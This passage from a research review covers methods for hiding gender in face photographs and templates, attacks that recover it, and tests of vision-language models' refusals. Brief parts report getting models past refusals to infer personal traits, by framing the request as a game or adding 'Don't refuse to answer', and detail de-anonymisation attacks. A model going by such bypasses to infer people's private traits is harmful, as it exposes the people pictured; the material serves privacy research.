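The fixed classifier had already reached its lowest accuracy at a perturbation strength of ε = 0.015. Retrained classifiers did worst at a much lower strength, between about 0.002 and 0.004, and stronger perturbations often made them more accurate than they were on unaltered images. Rezgui and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned to recognise the added noise. The perturbation may also have moved the groups past each other, as in the example above.

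Another of their results fits this second explanation. On the AgeDB collection, retrained classifiers were 89.0% accurate when every image had the strongest perturbation, but only 83.3% when half the images were unaltered. If strong perturbation reverses the groups, the classifier would have to learn contradictory rules from the altered and unaltered images.

At the best strength for each collection, retrained classifiers gave these results:

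| Collection | Gender accuracy (balanced) | Matching EER |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 85.0% → 75.9% | 0.48% → 0.62% |
| AgeDB | 93.4% → 87.0% | 5.08% → 6.00% |
| ColorFeret | 94.6% → 76.5% | 0.82% → 1.17% |

The method reduced gender accuracy while barely affecting face matching. Multi-IVE, which removes information from the template instead of changing the photograph, reached about the same gender accuracy on AgeDB but raised the matching EER to 10.9%. An adversary who retrains still identifies gender correctly at least three quarters of the time on every collection. Even that result may overstate the protection, because the researchers trained the information estimator and chose the strength on the same collections they used for testing.

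They could see no difference in the pictures at these strengths, so the method wouldn't hide gender from people. It may also be very fragile. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the value of ε for two of the collections, 0.00245, is about 0.6 of one step between the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would round such changes up or down, even before any compression.

### Local perturbations for shared photographs

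In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a tool for photographs on social media, where unnatural-looking pictures would put users off. They found that different attributes depend on different parts of the face, so their tool changes only the parts that matter most. It chooses these parts around facial landmarks by *simulated annealing*, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse choice early on to find a better one later.

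A generator then produces one perturbation for several attributes at once. Training guides the generator with the gradient of a stand-in classifier, much as the fast gradient sign method does. To keep the perturbation from depending too much on that classifier, the procedure averages gradients across attributes and penalises large variations. It also damages the perturbations at random so that the generator learns to make ones that survive damage. This could help on social platforms, which commonly compress and resize uploads.

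Yang and colleagues report that the tool's overall effectiveness fell by 17.2% on classifiers other than the one it was designed for, while that of earlier methods fell by more than half. On four commercial services, Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++, its protection was comparable to that of existing methods, and its images looked more natural. These figures combine several attributes and don't measure how well the tool hides gender alone.

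Yang and colleagues want to prevent automated analysis of large numbers of photographs, so they accept that people may still see some of the attributes. They assume an adversary who collects photographs in bulk and trains classifiers on public datasets. That assumption is realistic for many advertisers, but it leaves out someone who runs the tool on labelled photographs and trains on the results.

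CLOAK, a method from December 2025, reportedly brings gender accuracy on Adience close to chance. That figure alone doesn't show how accurate a classifier trained on CLOAK's output would be.

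## Attack studies: recovering gender from protected images and templates

Anyone who can download a gender-hiding app can run it on thousands of labelled photographs and train a gender classifier on the results. Researchers who attack these methods usually assume that the adversary will do this. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and few gender-hiding methods have a key.

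### Rules for a fair test

Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) turned this principle into a test procedure in *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They point out that most earlier studies assumed an attacker with limited knowledge of the protection. They instead assume an attacker who has obtained the stored images or templates, may know exactly how the method works, and has computing power and a collection of labelled faces.

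The tester first divides the photographs into at least three groups, keeping all pictures of each person in the same group. If someone appeared in both the training and test photographs, a classifier could get that person's gender right by recognising the face, which wouldn't show that it can infer a stranger's gender.

Under the strict protocol, the designers build the method with some of the groups, and the tester applies it to people the method has never processed. The tester splits these people into three sets, one each for training the attackers, adjusting their settings and running the final test. For example, with 10,000 people in five equal groups, two groups might be used to build the method and three to attack it, which leaves 2,000 people for the final test.

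When data are scarcer, a looser protocol lets the attackers train on altered pictures of people who also appear in the protection method's training data. The method may hide gender unusually well on those faces, so the attackers could learn from misleading examples, and the protection could then look better than it is. A third protocol covers methods that need no training, such as block shuffling.

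For templates, Terhörst and colleagues recommend several kinds of attacker, including random forests, support-vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression. The tester trains each one twice, on original and on altered data, and judges the protection method by the attacker that does best. For images, they also suggest neural networks. People can judge altered images too, but software may pick up traces that people don't notice.

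One of the recommended measures, the suppression rate, is easy to misread:

suppression rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a method cuts the best attacker's accuracy from 95% to 50%, the attacker does no better than guessing, but the rate (the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy) is only 0.45/0.95, or 47%.

Another measure subtracts the relative rise in matching errors from the relative rise in gender errors. If gender errors go from 5% to 20% (a rise of 300%) and matching errors from 1% to 2% (100%), the result is 3 − 1 = 2. The result depends heavily on the initial error rates. If gender errors had started at 1%, reaching 20% would be a rise of 1,900%.

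### Restoring altered photographs

Instead of training a new gender classifier, an adversary can clean up the altered photograph and run an ordinary classifier on it. Rot, Peer and Štruc's *PrivacyProber* (2022) tried this on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, MUCT and Adience. It recovered a considerable amount of the hidden information from every method it attacked, though some methods resisted much better than others. Among the methods, the journal version (Rot, Grm and colleagues, 2024) mentions adversarial perturbations and conditional synthesis, in which a network redraws the face to fit a chosen label, as PrivacyNet does.

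One way an adversary can restore a picture is *denoising*, which removes fine variation that ordinary photographs rarely contain. In the earlier example of a greyscale photograph, tiny changes to 50,176 pixels lowered a classifier's total from 3 to −2, or from 95% to 12% "male". Suppose the adversary replaces every 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. If the classifier's positive and negative weights are scattered at random, most of the changes within a block cancel out and only about a quarter of their effect remains. If the face itself also varies little within a block, the total rises to 3 − 5/4 = 1.75, or 85% "male".

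*Inpainting* deletes part of the picture and fills it in from the surroundings. An adversary can work across the face piece by piece, replacing every altered pixel with a predicted one. This should work well against a faint pattern of noise, but poorly if the surroundings also contain altered gender cues.

An *autoencoder* can also help. If it was trained only on ordinary faces, its compressed description of an image has little room for an unusual noise pattern, so the rebuilt image tends to leave the pattern out.

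The PriDSS paper used all three approaches, with quite different results. Rot and colleagues measured how well DeepFace could tell men from women before and after restoration:

| | PrivacyNet, gender AUC | PriDSS, gender AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image | 0.540 | 0.590 |
| After denoising | 0.545 | 0.603 |
| After inpainting | 0.540 | 0.602 |
| After the autoencoder | 0.550 | 0.554 |

None of the restorations helped much, and the autoencoder made gender slightly harder to infer from the PriDSS images.

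The type of alteration may partly explain the difference from PrivacyProber. The skin in a PriDSS image comes from another face, so the image looks ordinary and has no noise for a denoiser to remove. But this can't explain all of the difference, because PrivacyProber also recovered information from conditional synthesis.

The classifier's accuracy before restoration probably matters too. A perturbation that makes a classifier confidently wrong leaves a lot of accuracy to recover, whereas DeepFace was already close to chance on both sets of images. Restoration might help more with some other classifiers, whose error rates PrivacyNet pushed above 60%. The PriDSS experiment also used 2,000 generated faces, while PrivacyProber used real photographs.

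Three of PriDSS's four authors had also written PrivacyProber, so they knew how to run the attack. However, designers have little incentive to tune an attack against their own method. The test also used a fixed classifier, and a retrained one might recover gender more accurately.

Restoration can also reveal that someone has altered a picture. *Detecting Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) compares the predicted attribute before and after restoration. If the prediction changes, for example from "female" to "male", the picture was probably altered. The journal version of PrivacyProber reports high accuracy for such a detector, which needs no training on altered images. Detection alone defeats a method that always reverses the label, because the adversary then knows which predictions to swap.

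### An anonymiser that hides secrets

Retraining a classifier on altered images is a much better test than using a fixed one, but it can still miss information. Liu, Tan and Garg (2021) demonstrated this in *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs*. They took an anonymiser that replaces a person's face with someone else's while keeping the expression, and built a doctored version that also writes the original person's identity into the new picture.

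The doctored tool first identifies the person in the photograph. It then uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG compression, to describe the new picture as a mixture of wave patterns of different strengths. It stores the identity by changing the last binary digit of some of these strengths, for example turning 52 into 53. The expression and the replacement face determine which strengths it changes and in what order. Someone who knows the scheme can recognise the expression and the face in the picture, work out where the identity is stored and read it.

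Liu and colleagues checked the tool in two ways. For the weak check, they trained a classifier on original photographs and had it identify people in the anonymised ones. For the strong check, they trained it on anonymised pictures labelled with the true identities. They used FERG, a collection of six cartoon characters, and photographs of eight people from a collection called MUG:

| | FERG, honest tool | FERG, doctored tool | MUG, honest tool | MUG, doctored tool |
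|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified in the weak check | 17% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Identified in the strong check | 30% | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Identified by someone who knows the scheme | not applicable | 100% | not applicable | 97% |

A customer who ran the strong check would see almost no difference between the tools. In a second version, Liu and colleagues hid an 18-bit description of the whole photograph, from which they could rebuild a close likeness of the original. The strong check still identified only 30% of people. Liu and colleagues didn't test gender, but a gender label takes up one bit, so it should be easier to hide than the 18-bit description.

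This attack requires a dishonest toolmaker, and heavy compression would probably erase the message. Liu and colleagues also worry that an honest designer could leave a similar leak by mistake. But they doubt that a neural network could do all the hiding and reading. If one network can learn to read the message, a network in the strong check probably could too.

### Matching a stolen template

An attack on a protected template doesn't show which visible cues survive in an altered photograph, because a template is not a picture. Such attacks matter to people whose faces are in a company's database, even if they have never posted a selfie.

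The 2021 attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues relies on a side effect of face matching. Two strangers of the same gender tend to get a higher similarity score than two strangers of different genders, and this is especially true of the highest scores. A protection method has to preserve high scores or matching would fail, so it tends to preserve this pattern as well. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect labelled photographs, one per person, with about as many men as women.
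2. Run them through the protection method.
3. Compare the stolen template with each of the resulting templates.
4. Average the highest scores for men and the highest scores for women.
5. Choose the gender with the higher average.

Suppose the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55 for men and 0.63, 0.49 and 0.47 for women. The closest match is a woman, but the averages are 0.58 for men and 0.53 for women, so the attacker chooses "male". The researchers also tried a simple majority vote and averages that give more weight to the closest matches.

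They attacked PE-MIU, the block-shuffling method, and PFRNet, a neural network that separates gender from identity. The attacker's photographs always came from a different collection than the stolen templates. Using about ten scores, the attack identified gender correctly on average 89% of the time against PE-MIU and 80% against PFRNet. Using only the closest match, it averaged 85% and 75%.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on protected templates. Against PE-MIU, the best of these was 58% to 71% accurate, depending on the collections, while the matching attack reached 83% to 94%. Ordinary classifiers rely on each number being in its usual position, so shuffling makes them less accurate. But PE-MIU has to realign the blocks whenever it compares two templates, so an attacker who uses its comparison procedure doesn't need to undo the shuffling separately.

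The results for PFRNet are more mixed:

| Attacker's photographs | Stolen templates | Best ordinary classifier | Best matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Adience | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| Adience | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.9% |

Osorio-Roig and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers can't reliably predict gender from protected templates. The PE-MIU results are consistent with this, but a classifier reached 86% accuracy against PFRNet, higher than the matching attack achieved on any of the four pairs. Testing PFRNet with only one of the two attacks would have overstated its protection on some pairs, which supports the rule of trying several attacks and judging protection by the most successful one.

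### Rebuilding faces from shuffled templates

Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) attacked PE-MIU in another way in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*. They gave shuffled templates to a network that turns ordinary templates back into face images, then tried to infer gender from the rebuilt faces.

The study's summary gives a success rate of up to about 98%, but this figure concerns identity. It is the share of rebuilt faces that a matcher accepted as the right person when the researchers had shuffled only two of eight blocks. PE-MIU normally shuffles all the blocks at random, and the attack then did much worse. These are the results for templates of 512 numbers from a matcher called ElasticFace:

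| Numbers per block | Possible orders | Accepted as the right person | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 1 | 99.6% | 84–88% |
| 128 | 24 | 23.9% | 63–64% |
| 64 | 40,320 | 5.3% | 57–58% |
| 32 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 0.6% | 52–55% |
| 16 | about 3 × 10³⁵ | 0.1% | 51–52% |

For ArcFace templates, gender accuracy under random shuffling was only 49% to 57%.

These low figures are weak evidence that PE-MIU hides gender. The researchers trained the rebuilding network and the gender classifiers on unshuffled templates and did not try to undo the shuffling. With blocks of 128 numbers, an attacker could try all 24 orders and keep the one that gives the most convincing face. Someone who knows the random seed can reverse the shuffling directly, and the researchers expect such an attacker to recover nearly every identity. The matching attack did not need the seed or the right order.

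### FaceLinkGen

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a user's device converts a photograph into a protected form before sending it to a server, which is supposed to recognise the user without being able to see the face. PartialFace and MinusFace remove most of what people see in a face and scramble the rest. DecoyFace mixes in another person's face, so anyone who tries to rebuild the photograph gets the wrong person.

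The attack starts with two copies of one face matcher. The first copy, the teacher, receives the original photograph, and the second, the student, receives the protected form. Training changes only the student and minimises this loss:

loss = 1 − cosine similarity(student's template, teacher's template)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When the loss is close to zero, the student can compute almost the same template from the protected form as an ordinary matcher computes from the photograph. The attacker only needs to be able to run the protection and doesn't need to know how it works.

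Guo and colleagues then added a small classifier to the student and trained it on FairFace to predict gender, age and race:

| Input | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw images | 94.29% |
| PartialFace | 93.49% |
| MinusFace | 92.52% |
| DecoyFace | 89.39% |

PartialFace and MinusFace each reduce the attacker's accuracy by less than two percentage points. None of the three methods was designed specifically to hide gender, so these results don't refute a claim about gender privacy. A user might still reasonably expect that hiding a face from a server also prevents the server from inferring gender.

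Guo and colleagues also found why MinusFace and PartialFace had looked safe in earlier tests, in which their designers had tried and failed to rebuild the photographs with a network called a U-Net. When Guo and colleagues repeated the MinusFace designers' training procedure, the commercial service Face++ accepted none of the faces rebuilt from MinusFace as the right person, and 0.8% of those from PartialFace. After they added a normalisation step to the network and trained it with a different algorithm, the figures rose to 99.8% and 100%. The U-Net still failed on DecoyFace, but Face++ accepted 81% of the faces that FaceLinkGen generated from it.

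A version of the attack also works on altered photographs. Guo and colleagues trained it against four tools meant to keep a face recognisable to people but not to software, using pictures of 1,024 people for each tool. They then searched a gallery of 107,676 images, with either the query or the target picture altered. Before training, the matcher ranked the right person first in at most 3.6% of searches. After training, it did so in 48.4% to 89.6%, depending on the tool.

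With a gallery labelled by gender, a lookup attack at these rates would identify gender correctly about 74% to 95% of the time, if half of the wrong matches had the right gender.

### TEMPER and newly trained attackers

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER, their method of shortening templates to remove gender, with other defences, and TEMPER did best. Their experiments also show how much it matters to test a defence against newly trained attackers. For one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a new neural network trained on the same templates reached at least 62.2%.

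The kind of attacker matters even more for LEACE, an earlier method that removes the information a linear classifier could use. LEACE lowered a linear attacker's accuracy from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network's accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% on unprotected templates.

A method can also bring every attacker close to guessing by ruining the templates. At its strongest setting, PFRNet gave everyone almost the same template, and the matcher then recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs. Öztürk and colleagues therefore compare methods by how many genuine pairs they match while keeping the best attacker below a given accuracy. In the table below, the matching threshold accepts one stranger in a thousand, and FaRM is a method originally designed for text:

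| Best attacker's gender accuracy | TEMPER | FaRM | PE-MIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 52.5% | 82.4% | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| At most 55% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 87.9% |
| At most 60% | 94.2% | 80.0% | 87.9% |
| At most 70% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 94.6% |

Without protection, the system matched 97.6% of genuine pairs and the best attacker was 96.0% accurate. Reducing the attacker's accuracy to near chance therefore lowers the match rate by about 15 percentage points, while reducing it to 55% lowers the match rate by less than six. The PE-MIU figures may overstate the protection at larger block sizes, because an attacker who worked out the block order from the statistics of ordinary templates came within 11 points of the accuracy on unprotected ones.

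Much of TEMPER's effect comes from making the templates shorter. Cutting them from 512 numbers to 22 with principal component analysis, which uses no gender labels, lowered the best attacker's accuracy to 58.4%, while 82.3% of pairs still matched. But when shortening alone lowered that accuracy to near chance (52.5% or less), at most 5.1% of pairs matched.

Öztürk and colleagues also tested attackers trained on half the people in the test collection, whose photographs resembled the targets more closely. These attackers reached 53.6% against one setting of TEMPER, compared with 51.7% in the main test. They stayed below 52.5% against a more protective setting.

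TEMPER protects people only if the attacker has no labelled template of them, because matching still works. Whoever runs the face-matching system has to apply it, and it does not protect anyone whose original photograph is in the same database.

### When a weaker adversary is a reasonable assumption

These attacks have modest requirements. The matching attack needs a stolen template, a few labelled faces and a copy of the protection method. FaceLinkGen needs more training pictures, but limiting how often people can run the protection is not a reliable defence, because the attack on MinusFace was close to full strength after training on pictures of about 2,000 people.

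*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compare templates without decrypting them. Without the secret key, someone who steals the encrypted database can't compute similarity scores or train a useful classifier. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports a gender AUC of 0.50 for encrypted ArcFace templates. With PolyProtect, which transforms templates using polynomials, the AUC was 0.99, the same as with no protection.

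Encryption used to be considered too slow for face matching, but Guo and colleagues cite a system that needs only 2.83 milliseconds per comparison. Encryption protects templates from a thief who doesn't have the private key. But if the company running the system, such as a door-entry operator, holds that key, it can decrypt the templates and infer visitors' gender as easily as before.

A key can't protect a public selfie, so its protection depends on whether anyone bothers to attack the method. An advertiser who scans millions of photographs with a standard classifier has little reason to train a special one for an app that only a handful of people use. A test with a fixed classifier may be realistic for that advertiser, provided that it covers the classifier the advertiser uses and the compression the website applies.

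The assumption becomes less safe as the app becomes more popular, because one newly trained classifier would work on all its users' photographs. It is also unsafe for anyone with a determined adversary, such as an abusive former partner or a government. An adversary who can't infer gender from a photograph today can keep a copy and try again when a better attack appears.

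## Tests on vision-language models

Most of the adversaries described so far had to find or train a gender classifier, but someone with a vision-language model can ask it for a person's gender. The model processes the whole picture, so clothing or the contents of a room can influence the answer. It may also reveal gender without being asked, for example by writing "she" in a description of a park.

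### Gender without a gender classifier

The image–text model CLIP can label gender without training for the task. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, compared each photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a portrait photo of a man" and "a portrait photo of a woman", and chose the closer one. The best version of CLIP was right on 95.5% of 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience.

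CLIP's accuracy fell to 75.6% on images showing only the eyes. It labelled 98.8% of the men correctly but only 54.9% of the women, because most scores had shifted towards "male". Moving the threshold corrected for this, raising accuracy on women to 87.6% and lowering it on men to 82.5%. A classifier trained on CLIP's features did only slightly better overall. CLIP's original answers therefore greatly understated how informative women's eyes were.

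Vision-language models can infer a person's traits from photographs that don't show the person. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected Reddit photographs, mostly of rooms and objects, and labelled them with traits of whoever had posted them. Of the 554 labels, 128 were for sex. Some models refused up to 54.5% of the questions when asked plainly. Presenting the task as a game got around the refusals, and the best model then inferred 77.6% of all the traits correctly. The models worked 480 times faster than human annotators, at less than a hundredth of the cost.

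### Not knowing, not saying and refusing

A model that doesn't reveal a person's gender may be unable to infer it, in which case a forced guess would be no better than chance. It may instead be able to infer gender but leave it out of a description unless asked, or refuse to answer a direct question. Only inability protects someone from an adversary who rephrases the question, and even then a different model may be able to answer.

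It is often hard to tell a privacy refusal from an expression of uncertainty. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) asked the open model InternVL3 about gender in 2,200 images and counted 34.5% of its replies as refusals. The paper notes that the model often replied that the trait was difficult to determine, which expresses uncertainty rather than a concern for privacy. Adding "Don't refuse to answer" to the prompt lowered the figure to 11.2%. The model could therefore produce an answer in many of these cases, though the test didn't check whether the answers were right.

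A better test of inability is to require a guess on many labelled photographs. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses a suitable question: "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" Its images show faceless workers whose gender isn't visible, and it repeats the question without an image to find each model's default answer. The default matters because a model that calls every faceless firefighter male is relying on a stereotype rather than evidence in the picture.

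Researchers can also test the features inside a model. Sony and colleagues applied simple classifiers to these features and, for one model, BLIP-Large, inferred gender with 99.3% to 99.7% accuracy on the AgeDB collection. Anyone who can run such a model on their own computer can do the same, regardless of how the model would answer in a conversation.

*Physiognomy Revisited* reports a similar gap with sexual orientation. GPT and Gemini refused more than 90% of requests to say which of two people was more likely to be gay. The refusals had not removed the stereotype from either model, since Gemini almost always agreed to edit a photograph to make the person look "gay" or "straight", and GPT did so in 70% to 83% of cases.

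### How commercial models respond

A supplement to the published version of Kim and colleagues' paper, *Safe-LLaVA* (2026), compares two commercial models on questions about age, gender, race, eye colour and weight:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions refused | 100% | 2.4% |
| Refused when told not to refuse | 100% | 8.6% |
| General descriptions that mentioned at least one trait | 64% | 95% |

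GPT-4o refused every direct question about a person's traits, but it often mentioned traits when asked only to describe a picture. Kim and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 refused questions about gender and race but answered those about age, eye colour and weight.

Refusal rates can also depend on who is in the photograph. In *VISTA* (2026), the open model Qwen2-VL refused to describe Asian people 51% of the time and Black people 35% of the time. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 1.6% of the time for any group.

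These are older models, and companies can change a model's behaviour with each release. Tests of later models mostly measure privacy in general. *MultiPriv* (2025) covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It finds that 60% of widely used models can link private details to individuals, with up to 80% accuracy, in tests with invented people.

Prompt wording still mattered with newer models. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash annotate photographs for 22 kinds of private information. To avoid refusals, they asked whether each kind could be inferred, rather than asking for the information itself. They class gender as harmless alone but risky in combination with other information, and cite the finding that postcode, birth date and gender together identify 87% of Americans.

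### Changing the model

Kim and colleagues tried to stop a model from revealing traits by changing what it learns. The training data for LLaVA, a widely used open model, contains more than 400,000 references to gender. They had GPT-4o rewrite the data according to three rules:

- If a question asks about a personal trait, replace the answer with a refusal.
- If only the answer mentions a trait, replace it with a neutral word, such as "person" for "woman".
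- Otherwise, change nothing.

They then trained one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, with the same design and settings. GPT judged the replies:

| | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that left out gender | 10.6% | 95.1% |
| Direct gender questions refused | 4.9% | 99.7% |
| Refused when told not to refuse | 0.6% | 100% |

The new model, Safe-LLaVA, did about as well as the original on general questions about images. Instructing an ordinary model not to reveal traits was far less effective. Four open models given this instruction each refused at most 8% of gender questions.

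These results concern whether a model stays silent about gender or refuses to infer it. LLaVA processes photographs with CLIP's image encoder, and the Adience test showed that this encoder's features reveal gender. Training on rewritten captions teaches the model not to mention gender but probably leaves much of the gender information in its features. Safe-LLaVA also can't protect a selfie from an adversary who uses another model, so someone posting a photograph would have to change the image itself.

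### Teaching an image to get "unknown" as an answer

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, changed the image so that a model would decline private questions but still answer ordinary ones. Their program adjusts the pixels in small steps to minimise this total:

−0.6 × (average ln P(refusal) on private questions) + 0.4 × (average ln P(refusal) on ordinary questions)

P(refusal) is the probability of a reply such as "Unknown" or "Don't know". Raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 on the private questions lowers the first term from 1.38 to 0.13. The second term penalises refusals of ordinary questions. Each pixel value may change by at most 6 of its 255 steps, about 2% of the brightness range.

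The researchers tested this on 522 everyday photographs with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions:

| Model | Private questions answered | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5% → 23.6% | 95.2% → 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% → 24.8% | 93.4% → 88.6% |

Without the second term, BLIP2 answered only 74.8% of the ordinary questions. The protection was weaker on private questions that the program hadn't used when altering the image. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of these, and Otter answered 36.0%.

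The alterations barely worked on models other than the ones they were made for. On images altered for BLIP2 or InstructBLIP, Otter still answered about 93% of those unused private questions, as many as one would expect without protection.

The study also provides little evidence about faces, because it asked about sex only for the 299 photographs without people. The models had to guess the owner's sex from cues such as flowers or dogs. The share of questions they answered fell from 76.6% to 10.6%, but the test did not record whether the answers were right.

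### How PrivMark steers a model

*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) also alters only the image, but it targets the model's internal activity instead of particular words. As a model processes a picture and a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. *PrivMark* looks for one change in those numbers that makes the model leave traits out of descriptions, and another that makes it refuse direct questions.

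To find the first direction, the researchers took 4,397 pairs of descriptions from Safe-LLaVA's original and cleaned data. The descriptions in each pair differ only in whether they mention personal traits. The researchers ran both through the model, subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, and averaged the differences. The resulting *direction* is a list of how much to raise or lower each number. They found the refusal direction the same way, using 4,526 pairs that each contained an answer and a refusal.

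The two directions were almost perpendicular, so moving along one has little effect on the other. Suppose the model had only two internal numbers, with omission at (1, 0) and refusal at (0, 1). A shift of (1, 0) would encourage omission but not refusal. A shift of (1, 1) would encourage both, but its cosine similarity to each direction would be only 0.71, so a single image cannot align fully with both.

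PrivMark then computes a pixel change in 100 small steps. At each step, it adjusts the pixels so that the shift they cause inside the model aligns more closely with the chosen direction. A penalty discourages shifts perpendicular to that direction. For omission, PrivMark uses the model's activity across the whole image and question, while for refusal it uses only the activity at the last position before the reply, where the model selects its first word.

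Each pixel value may change by at most 26 of its 255 steps, or about 10% of the brightness range. This limit is over four times that of Fan and colleagues. The researchers describe the result as visually subtle. Each image takes 12 to 15 seconds to process.

### PrivMark's results

The test set, BioleakBench, has 400 images of people and 1,600 questions. Three questions per image ask for a general description, and one asks directly about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. A program counts words such as "young", "woman" and "he" in the descriptions and looks for refusals in the direct answers. To measure the damage to ordinary use, the researchers also put unrelated questions about other altered pictures to the models:

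| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait mentions removed by PrivMark | 59.8% | 69.4% | 85.9% |
| Removed by blur | 1.5% | 54.6% | 35.0% |
| Removed by pixelation | 0.8% | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Direct questions refused, original → PrivMark | 2.8% → 72.7% | 9.0% → 56.7% | 53.7% → 85.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions, original image | 62.3% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| Accuracy, PrivMark set for omission | 47.6% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
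| Accuracy, PrivMark set for refusal | 58.1% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Blur and pixelation had almost no effect on LLaVA. The model may have relied on coarse cues such as hair, or it may have kept writing "man" or "woman" regardless of what was visible. BioleakBench does not measure whether the stated gender is correct, so its results fit either explanation.

The PrivMark figures come from two separate versions of each image, one for each direction. A user who posts a single photograph needs both effects in one image, and the version that combined them was weaker. It removed 47.8% of trait mentions on LLaVA and 58.8% on Qwen, and raised refusals to 53.2% and 43.7%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell further, to 43.6% and 40.3%.

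A rival method, ImageProtector, raised Qwen's refusal rate to 96.6%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 31.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute the drop to the model also refusing unrelated questions. A high refusal rate is therefore of limited use unless the model still answers other questions.

### Why gender is hard to leave out

Xing and colleagues call gender the hardest of the five traits to suppress. A description can easily omit eye colour, but English sentences about a person tend to contain "he", "she", "man" or "woman". The results for gender alone were:

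| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender mentions removed by PrivMark | 23.3% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| Removed by pixelation | 0.1% | 70.6% | 39.2% |
| Gender questions refused, original → PrivMark | 0% → 52.1% | 7.5% → 44.3% | 8.4% → 61.0% |

Gender was clearly the hardest trait to suppress on LLaVA, but this doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen, PrivMark removed only 41.3% of age mentions and raised refusals about eye colour to only 16.8%. It was only slightly better than pixelation at removing gender mentions on Qwen.

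A model can write "person" and "they", so grammar doesn't force it to assign a gender. In one of the researchers' examples, LLaVA described "a woman sitting on a grassy hill" in the original photograph and "a person" in the protected one. In another, it began with "a person" but later wrote "he".

That slip shows why the percentage of removed words can mislead. If the original description contains "woman", "she", "she" and "her", and the protected one contains only "her", the program counts 75% of gender mentions as removed, but a reader still learns the person's gender. The share of descriptions with no gendered words would be more useful.

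A word count can also miss indirect disclosures, so Xing and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the replies. By this measure, trait mentions fell somewhat less, by 53% to 78%. But both methods measure only what appears in the models' replies. The refusal count also includes replies such as "cannot determine", and the study neither required the models to guess nor trained a gender classifier on their features. The results therefore don't show whether the models had become unable to infer gender.

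### Other models and compressed images

PrivMark carried over to other models better than Fan and colleagues' method did. Xing and colleagues computed changes on LLaVA, applied them unchanged to seven other models, and compared them with random noise of the same maximum size:

| Model | Mentions of all five traits removed by random noise | Removed by PrivMark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9% | 56.6% |
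| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% |

PrivMark outperformed random noise on every model, but by only three to seven percentage points on the three commercial models. GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 73.4% to 62.9%. An advertiser using one of these services would still get most of the trait mentions.

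Uploading the photograph weakens the protection further. After mild JPEG compression (quality 90), the protection removed 50.5% of trait mentions on LLaVA, down from 59.8%, and the refusal rate fell from 72.7% to 44.8%. At quality 50, the figures were 29.4% and 23.7%. Shrinking the image by a tenth made little difference.

### Adversaries who adapt

None of these three studies trains a new attacker on protected images or on the protected model. Kim and colleagues only told their model not to refuse, and Fan and colleagues reworded the questions. Xing and colleagues treat heavy compression as a simple adaptive attack, but leave open what someone could do by computing a counter-change to the pixels. They say that presenting PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee would overstate what they measured.

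An adversary might defeat PrivMark without a counter-change by retraining a gender classifier on altered photographs, which worked against several earlier methods. PrivMark takes 12 to 15 seconds per photograph, so it could alter 10,000 labelled photographs for the retraining in less than two days.

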